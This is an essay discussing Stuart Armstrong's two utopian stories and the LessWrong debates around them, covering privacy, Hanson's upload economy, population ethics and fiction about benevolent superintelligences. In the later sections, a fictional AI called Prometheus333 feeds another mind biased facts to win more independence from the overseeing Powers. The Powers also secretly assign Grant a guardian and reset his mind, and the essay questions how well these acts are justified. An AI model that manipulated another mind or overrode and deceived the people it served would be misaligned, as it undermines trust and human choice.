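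Some of Ishtar's day could still shock a visitor. Gunfire is street entertainment, and she goes to bed with a man whose name she hasn't asked. The most disturbing detail, which passes almost unnoticed, is that the priest downloads her full history and biological records before making the tea, and she agrees with a nod. Sigsimund has access to recordings of what Ishtar has done and felt for the past ten years. Yet she asks the priest not to pass around her memory of a batch of cookies, because it is "very private". A reader who cares about privacy might react much as Franklin would to the present, and might be just as mistaken, but Armstrong treats the lack of privacy as a joke and never argues that people are better off this way.

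The day after Armstrong posted the story, a commenter linked to Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary*. One reader was disturbed by the idea that a eutopia *has* to be scary, and wanted perfect safeguards against everything, including psychological disquiet, even if they then chose to turn them down. Another took Yudkowsky to mean that any plausible utopia would be scary because it would be different. A third thought that a story meant to persuade people that utopia could be interesting should not bring up all the scary parts.

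Another comment is almost certainly Armstrong's, because it describes writing the story. He found a non-scary utopia much harder to write than a scary one. Readers enjoy being scared, so he thought it far too easy to entertain them with something frightening and then ask them to trust that "it's actually good". A commenter replied that this is easy only for a writer who takes something bad and calls it good. A writer can also look for what they sincerely believe is best and find that some of it is frightening. The commenter added that many readers will disagree, "but that's fine".

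The reply shows that such a writer isn't cheating, but readers need more than the writer's sincerity to agree. Franklin could see for himself what had improved in the modern world. A reader of fiction has only what the author supplies, so the author must also argue that a frightening change is an improvement. Yudkowsky does this for his secret sciences by arguing that people value what they have had to discover. Armstrong could have made a similar case for a world without privacy, but the story would have been different and perhaps less suitable as a Christmas present.

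The links under *Eutopia is Scary* include a LessWrong post from 28 December 2011 called *Eutopia is Scary—for the author*. Its author is uncertain, but the title and date suggest Armstrong or someone who had followed this exchange.

Other writers have faced the same choice. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky remarks that people now discuss dystopias far more than possible utopias. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he places utopias on a spectrum from conservative to radical. He thinks a conservative utopia, which is the present with a few specific improvements, is clearly better than today but won't inspire anybody. A radical one, which doesn't try to resemble the present, sounds both closer to perfect and scarier. The technology in Armstrong's story fits the radical end, while most of its characters fit the conservative end. For example, Ishtar can go skiing on Mars with rockets,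 and one of the friends going with her disapproves of her boyfriend.

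## Whose utopia is it? Readers' objections and Armstrong's second attempt

Most comments on Armstrong's story praise it. One reader called it "magnificent", and another found it so enticing that they resolved to take more seriously the warnings about being seduced by their imagination. The few serious objections mostly concern people other than Ishtar.

### The violin and the boyfriend

Nero's ransom demand puts a Stradivarius at risk. One reader who liked the story felt "very uncomfortable" about this and said it made the place a utopia for Ishtar rather than for humanity as a whole.

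The reader objected that real stakes make one day of one person's life slightly more exciting, but if Ishtar fails, everyone alive and everyone yet to be born may lose the violin and the hope of making more like it. The reader could not see how the excitement could be worth more than that.

This is a little unfair to Ishtar, who asked for real consequences in all her adventures and would presumably find her way of life hollow without them. But if we count all her adventures in her favour, we also have to count all the damage they do. Armstrong calls the violin "her last Stradivarius", which may mean she once had others.

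Ishtar is also risking a violin that is part of everybody's history, whereas the painter risks a garden he made himself, and nobody seems to have asked everybody's permission. She pauses this same adventure to vote on extinct species, so people could vote on the violin too.

The reader proposed a different rule, under which Ishtar could never hear the violin again if she sacrificed it, but the rest of humanity still could. The stakes would still be real as long as the Machines never relented and undid her loss. Ted is already a stake of this kind. If Nero "kills" him, he will be alive and well, and everyone except Ishtar can still see him.

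But the reader's rule would change what Ishtar is risking. She sees her dilemma as a choice between culture and love, because a piece of cultural history could disappear. Under the rule, the culture would be safe whatever she did, so she would be choosing between two pleasures of her own, and she might hand over the violin with relief. Someone who wants her choices to matter beyond her own life would regret losing responsibility for the culture.

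The reader is still right about the violin, because wanting to matter to other people does not entitle anyone to gamble with what belongs to them. Ishtar could stake her own research into Stradivari's methods instead. Losing it would hurt her badly, but everyone else would only miss out on something they had never had.

The reader was also uneasy, though less so, that Ted could lose his girlfriend because *she* had wanted real consequences. Somebody misread this as a point about monogamy and replied that Ted probably didn't want it.

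Ted could change his mind about staying away from her, since only his own sense of honour would stop him from going back, but nobody could bring back a smashed violin. Still, he has only ever accepted mild, brief discomfort, and losing a lover usually hurts more and for longer. His setting apparently limits bodily pain but not heartbreak. Armstrong also describes the kidnapping as a "novel experience" for him, so Ted may not have known what to expect when he took up with an Adventurer.

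### Who would want to live there?

Another reader would happily have lived in the world of the story, but doubted that most people on Earth would, and was fairly confident that most people in history would not. The reader thought Armstrong had made a utopia for "contemporary liberal Westerners", and still considered that quite an achievement.

The reader gave no reasons, but some are easy to think of. Ishtar sleeps with strangers and nobody minds. The story uses religion as scenery, with lasers in the temple of Solomon and a priest with butterfly wings who casts a horoscope before making tea. A devout person from almost any century would find much of this offensive, or at least silly.

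Such a person could live differently, as some of the characters do. Albert wanted monogamy, Ishtar was a housewife for two decades, and she calls her grandfather "a bit traditional". But the choices in her world are mostly made by individuals, such as how exciting their own lives should be. People who want a communal day of rest, or a village that obeys its elders, need others to be bound by it too, and Armstrong does not show any community like that.

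On the other hand, most people in history lived with hunger and buried some of their children. They might have disliked a description of Ishtar's world and still been very glad to live in it. The reader's claim is more convincing about first impressions than about how people would feel after ten years.

One commenter thought the opposite, that it would be "a great world to bottle the reactionaries in". Someone asked whether this meant it was low-tech enough to please technophobes while everyone else did something weirder. Ishtar's morals are modern, but her pleasures, such as tea, gardens, skiing and gossip, are mostly old, so her world can be too liberal for most of humanity and too old-fashioned for some of LessWrong.

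### A billion times as many lives

The harshest commenter called the story a "tragic and horrifyingly wasteful dystopia" and hoped for a future more like the one the economist Robin Hanson has described. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to model a human brain in a computer before they could build human-level AI. The result, an "upload", would be a person running as software, which is quick and cheap to copy. Copies would compete for work, and wages would fall. Uploads willing to copy themselves anyway would come to outnumber the rest. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short.

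Critics call this future Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to grow until most people have barely enough to live on. Hanson defended it in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on a book by Bostrom. He argued that poor uploads would have to work many hours but would not be slaves. He said they need never feel pain, hunger or cold, and their surroundings would look luxurious to people today. Another commenter replied that minds indifferent to luxury would outcompete those it distracted from their jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings could not be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious.

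According to the critic of Armstrong's story, either *n* humans use up the resources of the cosmos on "tacky IRL [in real life] video games and sex with strangers", or a billion times *n* humans live "worthwhile productive lives". The critic thought the maths made the choice obvious.

Suppose a life like Ishtar's has a value of *q* and a life in the larger population has a value of *w*. The first population's total value is *nq*, and the second's is 1,000,000,000 × *nw*. The second total is greater whenever *w* is more than a billionth of *q*. If Ishtar lives for a thousand years and enjoys all of them equally, she gets a billionth of her life's value in about 32 seconds. Each person in the larger population would need to get only slightly more than that out of a whole lifetime for the second total to be greater.

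The sum is correct, but it depends on *w* being positive. Competition rewards minds for working, whether or not they enjoy it. If they suffer more than they enjoy, having a billion times as many is a billion times worse. If they feel nothing, the total is zero. Bostrom takes this last possibility seriously. *Superintelligence 18* summarises him as saying that artificial minds may in the long run lose consciousness or valuable experiences if those are not the most effective way to earn wages. Earth could then have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

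A reader who replied to the critic similarly doubted that the agents who survived in "Hansonian Hell" would be human in any meaningful sense. That doesn't defeat the argument, because a mind can be very unlike a human one and still enjoy its life. Hanson warns people against dismissing their descendants too quickly. Foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial society, and he thinks people should study a new way of life from the point of view of those living it before disowning them. This is good advice about minds that are merely strange, but it doesn't help if our descendants have no point of view.

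Some readers also rejected the idea of adding lives up. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. It therefore implies that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, Armstrong describes a worse implication of the same theory, that the better world could contain more people who suffer than the other world has happy people, as long as it also had enough lives barely worth living to make its total higher.

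The critic could object that "worthwhile productive lives" are much better than lives barely worth living. Plenty of people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would choose a billion good lives over a single excellent one. But then the argument depends heavily on the quality of the lives, and the arithmetic alone leads to the same conclusion when each life is worth 33 seconds of Ishtar's.

The critic must also defend the factor of a billion. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* considers the case where resources are limited, so a larger population has the greater total value only if its members get more value out of each unit of resources. The critic must therefore believe that a worthwhile life can use about a billionth of the resources that Ishtar's does. It might, if hers uses real triplanes and the others run as software. But adventures can run as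 software too, which would avoid much of the waste and be just as fun.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, says in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* that he wants as many of his future selves as possible to be having fun, but is not concerned with having more of them. He also asks whether it would make sense for the happy parts of a universe to create ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life. The total quality of life would stay the same, though happy lives would make up a larger share of the whole.

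In a LessWrong discussion, Hanson suggested that Armstrong must consider the typical life in history not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would prefer those lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them". He wanted a future with more excitement, freedom and fun, and would accept one with no mathematicians, no men and no copy of himself to avoid the Malthusian one.

Hanson has a good reply. He argued in the reading group that universal abundance is possible only if people strictly limit population growth, so it means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet. Nobody in Armstrong's story mentions such a limit, though Ishtar hopes for children and nobody has to die. Whether she owes anything to people who will never exist is a much older dispute that her happiness cannot settle. The critic's choice also leaves out other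 futures. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* starts a list of ways humanity might escape near-subsistence living, with six in its first version.

### Utopia on "hard mode"

Armstrong set himself a harder task in his second utopian story. He announced it in *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*, a day before releasing the story for "a certain well-known event", evidently Christmas. LessWrong dates the story 5 February 2020, which is probably when it was posted there later. Armstrong also entered it in a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

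He called the new story "utopia on hard mode". It would have no hidden flaw and no enemy, not even an external one like those that keep Banks's Culture novels exciting. Its people would do what they wanted rather than what they should. He thought a real utopia would have its share of "internet trolls and various fanatics", and that everybody, including them, should still enjoy living there.

That raises the question of what the AIs should refuse. Someone might ask to have all sinful thoughts purged from their mind, or to be copied ten trillion times. If the AIs always agree, some people will bring about terrible consequences, but if they refuse some requests, they are forbidding things in a utopia. Armstrong also worried about people who want to join a group that does not want them, and about people who enjoy being nasty.

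Armstrong did not mention the reader who thought his first world suited only liberal Westerners, but his new plan addresses the complaint. He wanted to keep whatever is good in every way of life, even a repressive theocracy, which might offer a sense of place or an enjoyable resignation to fate. He cited the influence of Scott Alexander's "Archipelago", a proposal for letting people choose among many communities with different rules.

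In *The Adventure*, an old man called Grant dies alone and wakes up decades later as a computer simulation, young again. Superintelligences called the Powers now oversee human society. His granddaughter, who has greatly increased her own intelligence, shows him around. Grant costs almost nothing to run, and he soon learns to duplicate himself. The technology is much like what Hanson describes, but competition does not drive everyone down to subsistence, and the constitution includes the warning that "duplication is not innovation".

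The troll is a woman in peacock feathers at a dinner party. The Powers put the truth about important matters into the back of people's minds, and she amuses herself by telling Grant falsehoods so that he can feel the corrections arrive. A bar above her head shows everyone that she has low honesty, so she can be as annoying as she likes without anyone having to believe her.

People who want to join an unfamiliar group change themselves until they fit in. Grant spends years preparing for the entrance test to a city built partly on the site of Rome, a run across a hundred kilometres of desert full of killer sandworms. He must also accept increases in empathy and tolerance for as long as he stays in the city.

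Armstrong's solution for strict traditional communities is stranger, because most people in his utopia live several lives at once, in separate copies called forks. There are neo-Catholic villages with celibate priests, and some are repressed and unhealthy. But a celibate priest may also be a prostitute in a palace of pleasure, and each fork can be sincere because the person as a whole is not missing anything.

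A sincere priest would probably be appalled, because he took his vow for his whole self and another fork is breaking it. The arrangement lets him feel pious without committing all of himself, and many believers would say that total commitment is the point. Armstrong has made room for far more kinds of people than in Ishtar's world, but the priest gets his village on terms that a contemporary liberal Westerner would accept more easily than he would.

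### Grant's demand for his own mind

Grant's granddaughter wants to teach him in stages how to alter his mind, through lessons hidden around a castle she has given him. He refuses to be treated like a child and demands full control immediately. "If a man can't handle his own mind, what can he handle?" he asks. She warns him that full control is extremely dangerous, then hands him a laptop with complete access to his own brain.

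Grant is sensible, so he begins by making himself a little more cautious. Greater caution makes him think of more things that could go wrong, so he increases it again. When his granddaughter returns, he is hiding in a fortress hundreds of kilometres wide, with twelve decoy copies of himself and an arsenal of nuclear weapons. She deletes the fortress and resets his personality.

He is furious because going mad was his own choice. She lists her justifications. Most moral systems and about 98% of the subcultures in her society would approve. The contract he signed before he was frozen permits it, and simulations of his past self agreed. Within a few more hours, nothing recognisably human would have remained of him, and what was left would have lost its human rights. Finally, she says he is about to give her permission retroactively, which he does after a while.

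The retroactive permission justifies less than it seems to. She asks the Grant she has just restored, and the terrified man in the fortress would surely have refused. Grant also works out that she would not have let him go mad in that way if she had not expected him to admit afterwards that she was right.

The danger to Grant's future choices is a better reason for the reset. Each change he made to himself also changed the person who would decide on the next one, so his first decision hardly authorised the last. He wanted a little more prudence and had no wish to spend his life in armour. Without the reset, there would soon have been no Grant left to change his mind.

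So the Powers mainly object to haste. The constitution includes the promise "Take the time, take the effort, you will become what you desire," and Grant eventually gets much of what he demanded. He earns the right to make some lasting changes without supervision. He gives up anxiety but arranges to receive a message whenever it would have pushed him to act. Later his granddaughter takes away his pain for good, and he doesn't notice for five minutes.

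Yet Grant has had a guardian all along, one of the superior minds that watch over every unmodified person, though his granddaughter believes he is unusual in having none. The Powers created his guardian, Boon, from an extrapolation of his own mind at the moment he woke up, and he discovers this only years later, on the dwarf planet Eris. He is delighted, and the two merge.

This fits badly with the Powers' principle that nobody should really believe anything false. The Powers keep some knowledge back so that people can discover it, and they may have counted this secret as part of that. But a man who had demanded to be left alone with his own mind might think it important to know that he wasn't. His later delight has the same weakness as his earlier permission, because the Powers know him well enough to predict it.

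Boon also helps to show who decides how free people should be. When Boon is new, another mind called Prometheus333 feeds it a biased selection of facts to persuade it that humans need more independence from the Powers. Boon notices, and the two settle on a compromise of 37% Boon's values, 56% Prometheus333's and 7% the average consensus. Boon is just close enough to human to have human rights, so this is in a sense a bargain between people, but Grant has no part in it.

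Grant does get a say in politics, where he argues for something much like what the critic of the first story called waste. Humanity is spreading through the universe as efficiently as it can, and he wants to divert some of that effort to exploring nearby worlds. The loss is small and measurable, he says, "but think of the adventure to be gained!" His listeners riot, as is traditional, and he later becomes the first biological man to walk on Eris.

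One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum has returned to *The Adventure* for years and thinks it does better than nearly any other story at creating a utopia they might want to live in.

### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into the concrete and the sublime. Concrete visions describe particular people doing particular things on a human scale, while sublime ones stress how far a very good future would exceed anything people can now understand. Carlsmith worries that concrete utopias are too small and familiar. He quotes Bostrom on great apes who wonder whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. The apes would be right about the bananas but miss nearly everything else. Sublime utopias avoid that mistake but can become so vague that nobody cares about them.

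Ishtar's world is concrete, and a severe reader could call her cookies and triplanes "bananas". Armstrong hints at something larger in the tea and in her grandfather, who has gone where she cannot follow. The second story describes a mind far beyond Grant's from the inside. It is more ambitious and harder to picture, and Armstrong admitted that it tells more than it shows. Carlsmith does not object to a concrete utopia that helps people feel that a better world is possible, as long as they don't mistake it for a forecast. Giving readers that feeling was roughly Armstrong's purpose at Christmas 2011.

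The LessWrong list of utopian fiction that includes both stories dates from late 2024 or after. Its compiler's favourite is the epilogue of Alexander Wales's *Worth the Candle*, because it shows that flaws remain even when someone has unlimited power, and that some people, perhaps many, will prefer the old world. In the epilogue, a farmer called Rance Su learns in his fields that he can now have anything he asks for. A visitor cures his bad knee and gives him a stack of gold. Then he looks at his crop, which nobody needs any more, and feels that all the work he has ever done was wasted.
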